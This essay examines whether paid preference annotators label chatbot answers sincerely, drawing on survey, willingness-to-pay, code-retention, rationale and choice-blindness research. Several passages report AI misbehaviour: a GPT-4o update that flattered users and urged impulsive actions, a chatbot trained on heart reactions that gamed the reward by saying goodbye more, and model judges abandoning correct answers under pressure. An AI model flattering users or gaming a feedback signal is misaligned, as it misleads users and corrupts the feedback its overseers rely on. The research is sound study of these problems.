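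The format most like preference labelling made people choose one of two applicants. It captured the origin penalty but overestimated one effect of long residence by 21 points, and its predictions correlated only 0.34 with the votes. The format most like the leaflets, a paragraph about a single applicant, found no significant effect of origin. Of the people who read single paragraphs, 72% accepted everyone, compared with 56% in the best format. Hainmueller and colleagues think people who saw one applicant at a time paid less attention, but they may also have accepted everyone to seem tolerant, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers add that people who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the tasks, but those people had twice as many applicants to judge.

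When students and staff at a university in Zurich did the forced-choice version, they did not penalize Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, and the correlation with the votes fell to 0.13. They may have been entirely sincere. Annotators who differ from a chatbot's users could also be sincere and predict the users' choices just as badly.

Secret ballots cannot be matched to survey answers, so the study compares groups of people more than ten years apart rather than individuals. The respondents also did not depend on the researchers for future work. The result is good evidence that people can be frank in paired comparisons, even on a sensitive subject, but it does not show that they stay frank when a requester can reject their answers.

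### What people say they would pay

Stated choices can differ from real ones even when there is nobody to please. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay "hypothetical bias". *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The gap was about 10 percentage points larger when researchers inferred the amount from choices among products than when they asked for it directly, although many marketing experts had expected the opposite. It was also larger for more valuable products, and when the same people faced both the hypothetical and the real question.

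Three earlier meta-analyses (Carson et al., 1996; List and Gallet, 2001; Murphy et al., 2005) focused on public goods such as roads. List and Gallet found a smaller gap for private goods, which is mildly encouraging for chatbot feedback because people use chatbots for their own purposes.

Overstating every amount by 21% would not change which of two products people seemed to prefer, but overstating some amounts more than others could. Suppose someone would really pay $10 for one product and $9.50 for another, but overstates the first amount by 21% and the second by 31%. They would state $12.10 and about $12.45, and would wrongly seem to prefer the second product.

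A mismatch between labels and later choices is not enough to show requester-pleasing, because an annotator may sincerely expect to like thorough, cautious answers and then find them tiresome when in a hurry.

### Ratings and later use of chatbots

Companies that run chatbots can compare ratings with what the same people do next. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, tested whether new users' first-day reactions predicted whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A 10-point rise in the share of heart reactions went with 8% higher odds of being active. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up reactions and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down reactions. These links are weak. If half of users would otherwise stay active, 8% higher odds would raise that share to 52%. The researchers controlled for how much people used the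 chatbot on the first day, but enthusiastic people may still give more hearts and come back more often.

Han and colleagues then trained a chatbot partly to earn hearts. The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more of them than the original, but the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the training had rewarded goodbyes. The trial counted hearts, so it cannot show whether people came back more often.

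According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and believes this helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

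Requester-pleasing is an unlikely explanation for those ratings, because the users were judging replies to their own messages and had no pay to lose. They may have enjoyed being agreed with at the time. OpenAI looks at usage patterns as well as ratings in such trials, so a few days of later behaviour might not have exposed the problem either.

Ratings can also stay high because people never notice the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It flagged those that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was far below average where there were signs that the chatbot had distorted users' actions or value judgements. These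 signs often included regret, for instance over sending a message the chatbot had written. But approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs. A user who comes to believe a conspiracy theory with a chatbot's help may well keep using the chatbot, and a researcher who checked ratings against later use would count the favourable rating as confirmed.

### Accepted code that developers delete

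Programmers leave a more detailed record, because the file shows what happened to each AI suggestion they accepted. Accepting a suggestion resembles giving a favourable label. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed suggestions that 1,141 developers had accepted. The developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion. These developers were not being paid to approve of anything, so a high rate of reversal can occur without requester-pleasing. Some may have accepted a suggestion only to try it out.

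How much people keep depends heavily on the task. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, reanalysed records of people who wrote or programmed with AI help. Programmers kept intact 13.7% of the completions they had accepted and discarded 62.2%, while writers kept 92.8% of the characters that the AI had inserted. This does not mean that the writers liked their suggestions more, because a programmer has to deal with code that fails to run, while a writer can leave a dull sentence in place. Davalos and Zhang also measured the two differently, counting whole passages of code but single characters of prose. Even for code, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that whether AI-written code is judged short-lived depends on the measure used.

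Self-reports are a poor substitute for usage logs. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), half of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had not changed how often they edited their code. Yet logs showed that deletions by AI users had risen by about 102 a month, compared with about 8 a month for developers who did not use AI. Researchers who want to know which assistant annotators use at home should check the logs with the annotators' permission.

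### Ratings before and after the outcome

Some labels fail to predict later choices because the annotator lacked information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people on Prolific visit a mock online shop. Each had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from a chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

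The researchers trained one chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model playing the customer gave the feedback in both cases.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
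| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned what they had bought. One chatbot had been trained on immediate feedback, which encouraged false claims, such as that a television met the 8K requirement when it did not. Once people found out, its rating fell by more than a point. The requester and the pay were the same for both ratings, so a wish to please cannot easily explain the drop. In the choice formula, learning the outcome changed u but not λ.

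The purchases were imaginary and the researchers had assigned the requirements, so the regret had no real consequences. Still, the experiment suggests that anyone who checks labels against behaviour should make sure annotators know as much about the answers when they label them as when they later choose. Otherwise, the person checking will mistake labels given out of ignorance for labels given to please the requester.

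### Labelling for pay, then choosing for oneself

A test for annotators could recruit people who already use chatbots for their own tasks. A requester would pay them to compare answers from two assistants, one tuned to be direct and the other to hedge, and say which answer they would rather receive. The requester would also randomly split them into two equal groups and give each a different demand treatment, one favouring direct answers and the other hedged ones.

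Two weeks later, a separate organisation lets the same annotators try both assistants on their own questions, under neutral names, and then choose one to use free for a month. The annotators know that the requester will never see this choice. Unlike a vote on a comparison site, it determines which assistant they get to use. Both assistants should have the same speed and usage limits. After the month, the annotators choose again, which shows how well the first choice predicts the second.

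To get several choices from each person, the researcher could ask which assistant they want for health questions, for work and for travel, and then carry out one of these choices at random. People have a reason to choose honestly each time because any choice might be the one carried out. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe marketing studies that use this method.

The demand treatment and the later choices together can separate deference from persuasion. Suppose everyone starts with u = 0.4, and the chance of choosing the direct assistant equals the chance of choosing a direct answer in private. In one version, annotators please the requester (λ = 0.8). In the other, the statement persuades them and changes u itself by 0.8 in the direction of the stated expectation.

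| Requester expects | Direct answer labelled better, either version | Direct assistant chosen later, if pleasing | Direct assistant chosen later, if persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 77% | 60% | 77% |
| Hedged answers | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The two versions have identical labels but different later choices. Comparing random groups also removes much of the problem caused by hypothetical bias. If people overestimate how much they like thorough answers, they should do so in both groups, so the difference between the groups will stay roughly the same.

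Lasting effects of the labelling are harder to remove. A habit could carry over, as in Treiman and colleagues' experiments. Annotators who chose hedged answers to please a requester might later choose the hedged assistant out of habit, which would look like persuasion. A longer gap between labelling and the choice would help if the habit fades.

The test also needs many people, because each provides only a few later choices. With one choice per person, about 25 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting persuasion as strong as in the table. Detecting an effect the size of the average response to the weak demand treatment would require about 1,130 in each group. If a smaller study found a change in the labels but not in the later choices, the later choices may still have changed by an amount too small for the study to detect.

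### When later choices mislead

This approach assumes that behaviour reflects a person's preference more closely than a label does, but sometimes the label is closer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers who had accepted a larger share in the past. Those developers may like the suggestions, or they may accept them out of habit. An annotator who has used the same assistant for two years might likewise keep using it out of habit while honestly labelling a rival's answers as better.

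Price also affects what people choose. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) reports that the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, are not necessarily the ones with the most likes. Downloads favour small models, which are cheaper to try. The free month in the design above removes price as a factor, but not temptation. Someone may believe that cautious medical answers are better for them, label accordingly, and then pick the direct assistant late at night because its answers are quicker to read. In that case, the label may reflect their genuine preference better than the choice does.

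Annotators' private choices can also differ from their labels because the task asked for something other than their own preference. Carla, who follows her guidelines, and Farid, who is teaching the chatbot, could both use the direct assistant at home without having misreported anything. The test is fair only when the task asked annotators which answer they would want for themselves. It also works only for questions they might really ask. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators' priorities may not match those of ordinary users, and an annotator who never files a tax return has no later behaviour to compare with a label on tax advice.

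Labels on harm are the hardest to check, because an annotator who marks a request for help with poisoning someone as dangerous will probably never face a matching choice in private. A secret, binding vote could partly substitute for that choice, as in the Swiss referendums, where people voted on a decision that mostly affected someone else. A developer could let annotators vote secretly on how cautious a chatbot should be with certain requests, promise to apply the result to a version that the annotators and others will use, and compare the votes with their paid labels. Some annotators might still vote for what they think the developer wants, but they would gain nothing by it because the developer could not tell how each person voted.

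## Rationales that repeat the guidelines

Some requesters ask annotators to explain each label in a sentence or two. In principle, this explanation, or rationale, could show why the annotator chose the label. If Ben wrote that he chose the hedged ibuprofen answer because the company likes caution, the requester would know his motive without running an experiment. But he is more likely to write that the answer is accurate, clear and complete, in words he learned from the guidelines. A requester who reads hundreds of rationales like that may suspect that the annotators have stopped judging for themselves.

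Requesters have practical reasons to collect rationales. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) had 599 people compare messages drafted by AI assistants, looking for private details that the assistants should have left out. Each of the 3,516 annotations needed a rationale of at least 12 words. During training, a language model received the annotators' labels and rationales for a prompt before it judged new responses to that prompt, so a vague rationale would have been of little use. Tamber and colleagues therefore used another language model to check how specific each rationale was, and removed annotators after confirming by hand that their work was poor. In their review of annotation research, Munir and colleagues mention that rationales can also be used to distinguish real agreement among annotators from careless work.

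Guidelines differ in how much they prescribe. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared research reports and gave the main reason for each choice in one to three sentences. The researchers set no weights for the qualities of a good report because they wanted to learn how people trade them off. Other requesters rank the criteria in advance, and a rationale that cites the top criterion then reveals less about the annotator.

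### Reasons in the HelpSteer datasets

The best-known public preference data with written reasons comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons between two responses, with a justification for each choice. Its guidelines required annotators to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if all else was equal. The final dataset has 24,698 justifications, averaging 483 characters.

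The researchers sampled one justification per comparison and had a language model sort them by topic. Of these, 90.1% discussed the five HelpSteer attributes or something close to them, such as whether a response was informative or well written. Only 5.9% discussed style, such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidance had kept annotators focused on substance. That may be right, but annotators who chose a response for its friendly tone and then gave an approved reason would produce the same figures. The model also classed 1.4% of justifications as mentioning "sycophantic" factors. The term refers here to chatbot responses that match the user's style or beliefs, so the figure does not measure whether annotators were trying to please NVIDIA.

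Simple word counts from the same dataset conflict. The 2024 paper reports that 12.9% of justifications contained a word associated with correctness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.7% for the older data, using the same word list. The newer figure is more plausible, because the list includes common words such as "correct", "information" and "missing", and a typical justification was about 100 words long.

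For HelpSteer3-Preference itself, more than 6,400 annotators compared over 40,000 pairs of responses under stricter rules for justifications. They had to write 10 to 50 words, open with a set sentence stating which response was better and by how much, and avoid vague statements. They also had to avoid phrases such as "I think that", which readers might have taken as a sign of a personal view.

Annotators who compared programming answers received extra instructions to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles. Their justifications differed from those given for general questions.

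| Share of justifications with words about | General | Code | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 8.6% | 12.5% | 45% |
| Verbosity | 31.3% | 38.0% | 21% |
| Helpfulness | 17.2% | 19.6% | 14% |
| Correctness | 49.4% | 55.1% | 12% |
| Coherence | 50.0% | 54.0% | 8% |

The researchers attribute the increases for verbosity and complexity to the extra instructions. These are the two largest increases, which supports their explanation. But the justifications for code were also 8% longer, so every kind of word was more likely to appear. The annotators also had software experience and were judging longer responses, so they might have written more about detail and simplicity even without the instructions.

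These are counts of topics, and the two papers do not report how much text annotators copied. Anyone could calculate it, since NVIDIA has published both the justifications and most of the guidelines. However, the published text leaves out the 7.6% of justifications that the researchers dropped in 2024 because the annotator never said which response was better. In some of these, the annotator wrote that the two responses were equal, although the form did not have that option. Dropping them removed some of the clearest written evidence that an annotator had no preference.

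The 2024 team also tested whether the written justifications helped to train a reward model. A model that learned to write a full justification before naming the preferred response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while one that learned only to name the preferred response scored 90.0. The justifications may have contained little information beyond the label, or the model may have spent its training learning to write like an annotator, which is harder than picking a response.

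### Templates that nobody requested

Researchers dealt with formulaic explanations well before chatbots. For *e-SNLI* (2018), crowdworkers explained why one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Some just joined the two sentences with the word "implies". According to the review *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), the researchers listed 56 such templates, flagged every explanation that was fewer than ten small edits away from one, and had the flagged 11% rewritten. *NILE* (2020), which used the same data to train a model, also left out any explanation that contained either sentence in full.

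Most of the remaining explanations still followed a pattern. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) lists the common ones, such as "X is a type of Y". The researchers had not asked for any template and considered the patterns a natural result of the task. If one sentence mentions a dog and the other an animal, there are few ways to explain the connection. Similarly, if only one of two chatbot answers contains an error, hundreds of annotators may write that the other is more accurate.

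Repetition can also reflect one person's writing habits. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), four clinicians reviewed criteria for judging AI advice on hospital patients. One wrote 275 of the 387 rationales, in long passages that followed the same patterns from case to case. Another wrote brief notes such as "fall risk identified". Both worked for the same requester, so the difference in style is weak evidence of who was more eager to please.

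### Four measures

Suppose the guidelines for the ibuprofen question include this passage: "Choose the response that is accurate, clear and complete. On medical questions, prefer responses that acknowledge individual circumstances and encourage the user to consult a professional." Two annotators choose the hedged answer. Their invented rationales are:

- **Reciting:** "This response is accurate, clear and complete, and wisely encourages the user to consult a professional."
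- **Specific:** "It mentions medical history, and a pharmacist once stopped my father taking ibuprofen because of his kidneys."

Before measuring anything, the researcher removes any wording the requester prescribed. Otherwise, a required opening such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2" would add eight copied words to a rationale, even if the rest was original.

The simplest measure is the share of a rationale's content words that also appear in the guidelines. The researcher ignores grammatical words such as "the" and "is", and treats "encourages" and "encourage" as the same word. The reciting annotator used nine content words, and all but "wisely" appear in the guidelines. The specific annotator also used nine, but only "medical" appears there.

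The researcher also looks for the longest run of words that appears in both texts, since long runs rarely match by coincidence the way single words can. In the reciting rationale, the longest run is the seven words "encourages the user to consult a professional".

Both measures miss paraphrase. An annotator could write, "It's correct, easy to follow, covers everything and tells people to see an expert," without using a single content word from the guidelines. To catch this, the researcher can compare meanings with the kind of software that Ghafouri and colleagues used to find similar prompts. If it turns the two texts into lists of numbers a and b, their similarity is

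a·b / (|a| |b|).

The specific rationale would also score somewhat higher because it is about medicine, so the researcher should compare that score with the rationale's similarity to another company's medical guidelines that make different points.

The fourth measure tests whether a rationale is specific, without using the guidelines. A reader sees the rationale and ten pairs of answers, and tries to pick the pair it was written for. If every pair contains a direct medical answer and a hedged one, the reciting rationale fits all ten, so the reader has to guess and will be right about 10% of the time. The specific rationale mentions ibuprofen, so the reader should nearly always find its pair.

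| Measure | Reciting | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Content words that appear in the guidelines | 89% | 11% |
| Longest copied sequence | 7 words | 1 word |
| Similarity of meaning to the guidelines | High | Low |
| Expected success in the matching test | 10% | Near 100% |

If readers match 40% of a dataset's rationales correctly, and guess whenever a rationale gives them no clue, the share of rationales that identify their pair is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 33%. This result depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If the pairs come from different questions, readers can match a rationale by the word "ibuprofen", which shows only that the annotator read the question. A harder test would use ten pairs of answers to the same question, so that readers have to rely on the remark about medical history. If several of the hedged answers mention medical history, even the specific rationale may not identify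 its pair.

A language model can do the matching cheaply, but people should check a sample of its work. *e-ViL* (2021), which adapted the e-SNLI explanations to images, is a precedent. Its keyword filter removed 4.6% of the examples, and a sample of 535 that the researchers had examined suggested that all the removed examples were poor.

### Annotators who never saw the guidelines

A high echo score means little by itself, because "accurate" and "clear" are words most people would use to praise an answer. The researcher needs a comparison group of annotators who judged the same pairs without seeing the guidelines. Suppose 60% of the content words in rationales from annotators who saw the guidelines also appear in the guidelines, compared with 45% in the comparison group. Then the guidelines account for only 15 percentage points of the overlap, and common vocabulary accounts for the other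 45.

Annotators should be randomly assigned to see the guidelines or not, with the same length limits and pay for both groups. The matching test can use the same groups. If readers correctly match 30% of rationales from annotators with guidelines and 40% from those without, the study would need about 350 independent rationales per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used instructions that would suit the comparison group. They asked people on Prolific to score chatbot responses from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important, and to imagine how happy they would be to receive each one. A separate group first checked the same responses for a list of errors, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements, then gave an overall score.

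Among people who had checked for errors, overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. Hosking and colleagues concluded that the list had primed them, drawing their attention to certain faults and so changing how they judged the whole response. Priming would be another innocent reason for a rationale to echo the guidelines. An annotator who has just read the word "complete" may notice a missing dosage, sincerely prefer the other answer, and write that it is more complete. Like Dev's, this preference depends on what comes to mind, which the guidelines have changed.

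The correlations are weaker evidence of priming than they seem, because the group whose scores correlated more strongly with the error marks also made those marks. Someone who thinks a response contains a false statement will mark the error and give a low score, while someone in the other group may never notice it. The correlation would therefore be higher in the first group even if the list had no effect on anyone's overall judgement. A fairer test would compare both groups' scores with error marks from a third group.

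The average scores avoid this problem, and they differed only slightly between the two groups. People without the list gave the models Falcon 40B and MPT 30B 3.79 and 3.76, while people with the list gave them 3.66 and 3.77. The list may have reversed the order of the two best models, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Changing the words, then the meaning

To test whether annotators who echo the guidelines also judge by them, a researcher needs more than a good comparison group. The researcher can randomly give each annotator one of three versions of the guidelines. Under the original version, annotators should prefer responses that "encourage the user to consult a professional". The reworded version keeps the meaning but uses different words, such as "suggest that the person speak to an expert". The reversed version keeps most of the original words, but annotators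 should now prefer responses that "do not encourage the user to consult a professional".

The table shows what to expect from four kinds of annotator, compared with the original version.

| Annotator | Wording of rationales, reworded version | Labels, reworded version | Labels, reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard and borrows its words | Changes | Same | Change |
| Applies the standard in their own words | Same | Same | Change |
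| Borrows the words but judges independently | Changes | Same | Same |
| Ignores the guidelines | Same | Same | Same |

Some annotators may take their rationales almost entirely from the guidelines but still choose labels that reflect their own preferences. They may quote the guidelines because it is the quickest way to fill in a required field. A requester who discarded every label with a formulaic rationale would lose these genuine preferences.

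If the labels change when only the wording of the guidelines does, the two versions probably meant different things to annotators. Before the study, the researcher can ask other people to apply each version to some test cases and check that their answers match. Both versions should list the criteria in the same order, because moving one to the top might make it more noticeable. Showing that the wording has no effect on labels also takes a large sample, since detecting a 6-point change requires over 1,000 independent labels per version.

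The researcher cannot tell Carla, who is applying the guidelines as her task requires, from Ben, who was asked for his own view, with the reversed version alone, because both would change their labels. To find people like Ben, the researcher has to ask annotators which answer they would rather receive and present the passage as background about how the company writes its answers. Annotators whose labels then follow the passage are either trying to please the requester or persuaded by the passage.

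The closest experiment to this design used hate speech. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender on a five-point scale of harm. Before rating, 60 of them talked with a chatbot about a related story and their own experience. The chatbot turned the conversation into a short first-person narrative that they could reread while they worked. The other 44 rated the posts without this conversation. Both groups answered the same request for a rationale, which asked whether their identity or experience had affected their reading.

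Both the rationales and the harm ratings differed after the conversation. In a sample of 240 rationales from 24 people, 50.8% of those written after the conversation appealed to the annotator's own experience, group or knowledge of how such language is used, compared with 20.8% of those written without it. The average harm rating was 3.12 after the conversation and 2.78 without it. The researchers acknowledge that the higher ratings could be a response to demand characteristics, since a long conversation about personal experience gives annotators a strong hint about the study's purpose.

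Their main argument against this is that disagreement increased when people saw the conversation, whereas they would expect a shared hint to bring people together. Entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives a post the same rating and about 2.32 bits when all five ratings are equally common, rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. But a hint that generally pushed ratings towards "harmful" could also have raised entropy by evening them out. Without the conversation, people chose "not harmful" for 23.2% of ratings and "clearly harmful" for 9.5%. With it, they chose each for 17.3%.

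The posts about gender fit the researchers' explanation better, because their average rating hardly changed while entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. But annotators who sensed that the researchers wanted personal readings might each have supplied a different one. The rationales also became more personal mainly where they drew on the narrative, so some annotators may have been echoing that text as others echo guidelines. The conversation changed the words annotators had read, the ideas they had considered and the apparent purpose of the task all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

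### Reciting without pleasing, and pleasing without reciting

An annotator who recites the guidelines may be trying to please the requester, but may equally be applying a standard the requester taught, working in a second language, or rushing. Other evidence can narrow down the cause. Rushed annotators should spend less time on each pair and miss obvious planted errors. Annotators working in a second language should write more varied rationales in their first language. Those applying a taught standard should be able to say so when asked whether they gave their own view or the requester's. A demand treatment, in which the requester states an expectation, can then test whether the annotators who echo the guidelines most also shift their labels most.

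Low echo is no more conclusive. Ben could prefer to receive the direct answer but choose the hedged one for the company's sake and write, "The line about asking a pharmacist might save someone with bad kidneys." This rationale is true, uses his own words and names a detail of the answer, and it would pass all four tests. People can also sincerely explain choices they never made, and a language model can generate fresh wording to justify any choice.

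Screening rationales for detail may encourage this. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference knew they had to avoid vague statements, and those who want to keep their work will learn to mention something specific. In PrivacyAlign, annotators submitted their labels and rationale, then saw an AI-written list of the details in each response and could revise what they had submitted. An annotator could then add a detail from the list to a vague rationale and pass a check for specificity without having noticed that detail when choosing.

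## Rationales for choices the annotator did not make

A specific rationale shows that an annotator has read the response, but people can be wrong about why they chose something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position and they cited differences between the stockings.

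The preference for the right shows up only in the totals, so nobody could tell which individuals had given a false reason. The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a way to test individuals by asking them to explain a choice they had not made. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

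In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces on cards and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants remarked on the swap in only 13% of these trials. Including swaps they identified afterwards, the total was at most 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

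Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, for example citing a smile while looking at a solemn face. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices.

### Swapped chatbot responses

Wu adapted this method to preference labelling. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, Wu showed them a single response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, this was the response they had rejected. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Wu used language models to sort the justifications by content, then checked the results by hand.

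| What the justification fits | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swapped response | 42 (21%) | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped response contains |
| The original choice | 69 (34.5%) | Praises details about Columbus that only the original choice contains |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |
| Reports the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |

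In one case, the question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star, and the participant chose a response that explained the connection through the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant called this response "specific and accurate" and cited the remark about brightness. This rationale would score well on any measure of specificity, but it cannot explain the original choice because it describes the response the participant rejected.

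Only 42 of Wu's justifications clearly defend the swapped response, while 69 defend the original one. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) found something similar in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, where 62% of responses from people who had not detected a swap still matched the initial preference. Wu's 69 justifications may come from people who wrote from memory without reading the page closely, or from people who saw the mistake and explained their real choice without mentioning it.

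The experiment also does not show that 91% of labels are wrong. Participants had already clicked on the response they preferred, and Wu changed only what they saw next.

### What silence means

Some participants may have noticed the swap and gone along with it, although Wu writes that demand characteristics cannot explain the effect. The page presented the swapped choice as theirs and asked them to defend it, which is a strong cue about what the requester expected. They also needed an approval rate of at least 95% on Prolific to take part, so they had some practice at satisfying requesters.

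This seems to have happened in Wu's study. Eleven people reported at least one swap, and nine others reported none but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. The nine may have stayed silent out of deference, or they may have realized what had happened only when the questionnaire prompted them. These 20 people were the 40% of participants who showed some awareness. Even if they noticed all 80 of their swaps, silence would not explain the other 120 unless the other 30 participants also kept quiet in the questionnaire, where they showed no awareness.

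To support the claim, Wu cites only Remington, White and colleagues (2024), *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*. They compared 16 autistic adults, whom they expected to be less susceptible to social demands, with 21 non-autistic adults, and found equivalent rates of choice blindness for faces. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.93 SD, so the study could have missed a considerable effect of social demands. The argument also fails if both groups assumed that the wrong face was part of the task.

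Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people often make that assumption. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the swaps, they picked out 83% of the ones they had not mentioned. Nine of the ten people who never spoke up said they had thought the wrong images were part of the experiment. One participant reacted with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for choosing it.

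In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Chatbot responses could be closer to either case, depending on how well people remember them. Participants' pupils also widened when they saw a swapped image, whether or not they said anything, which suggests surprise but does not prove that they knew what had surprised them.

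Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment showed that participants had not merely been afraid to speak up. But someone reluctant to contradict an experimenter may be reluctant in the interview too. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014), detection among 87 adolescents was about 10% at the time and over 54% afterwards.

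People also report more swaps when they trust the experimenter less. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, interrupted a face experiment with a fake computer error, which an actor fixed either confidently or clumsily. After the clumsy fix, 44% of people reported the next swap, compared with 11% after the confident one. In an online version with 442 people, a welcome message that made the researchers seem inexperienced also increased reports, but only on the first swap.

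An annotator who thinks "I must have clicked the wrong one" believes what the page shows, while one who thinks "that's wrong, but they want a reason" is trying to please its author. Marchant and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations. Their first experiment also gives some evidence against simple awkwardness, because participants could report a swap by clicking a button marked "I chose the other card", yet only 13% of the control group did so on the first swap.

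Wu argues that developers can treat people who fail to notice a swap the same as people who notice and stay silent, because platforms record only the label. But the distinction matters a great deal to anyone trying to learn an annotator's motive.

In another experiment, Wu used language models as judges and tested separately whether they noticed a false account of their choice and whether they gave in to pressure. When an experimenter calmly told them that they had chosen the other response, nine of fifteen models almost always objected. But when the experimenter stated their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider it, the median model gave in 91% of the time (leaving out two models that Wu had tested with faulty instructions). The results show that a judge can correctly identify what it chose and still abandon that choice under pressure. They do not show how people behave, because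 the models could see their earlier answers and the people in Wu's experiment could not.

### Paying people to report the swap

A researcher could pay people to report errors to find out how much of their silence about swaps is deference. Two earlier studies offered rewards for other things, and neither reward increased reports of swaps. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants better odds in a raffle for choosing well, and Krusche, Kraft and colleagues, in *Investigating the Influence of a Time-based Incentive on Choice Blindness Detection Rates*, told students they could leave early if they did well in a quiz.

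Announcing the payment in advance would make people watch for swaps, so they would notice more of them as well as report more. It is better to make the offer a surprise. After one justification page, the researcher asks whether the page showed the response they had chosen, and offers a dollar for a correct answer. A random half get this question after a swap, and the other half after a genuine page. Each person is asked only once, because the question would make them suspicious.

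Suppose 50% of people say the response was wrong after a swap, and 10% say so after a genuine page. If people who missed the swap say "wrong" as often as people who saw a genuine page, then (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 44%, noticed the swap. If only 9% report it without being asked, about 35% noticed but said nothing until asked.

The question might also help people remember a choice they had not been thinking about, which would make 44% too high. Another group should get the same question without the dollar. Since both groups are prompted to think back, a higher rate with payment would suggest that some people were holding back, though money may also make them try harder to remember. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 385 people in each group. The researcher should then ask those who noticed why they said nothing, since some will have assumed they clicked the wrong option.

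Some swaps would probably go unnoticed even with payment. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (2022) reports that online participants who were told to look for false feedback still accepted some choices they had not made. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) found that warning people about possible errors made them detect swaps faster but not more often. Johansson and colleagues, by contrast, were sure that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them.

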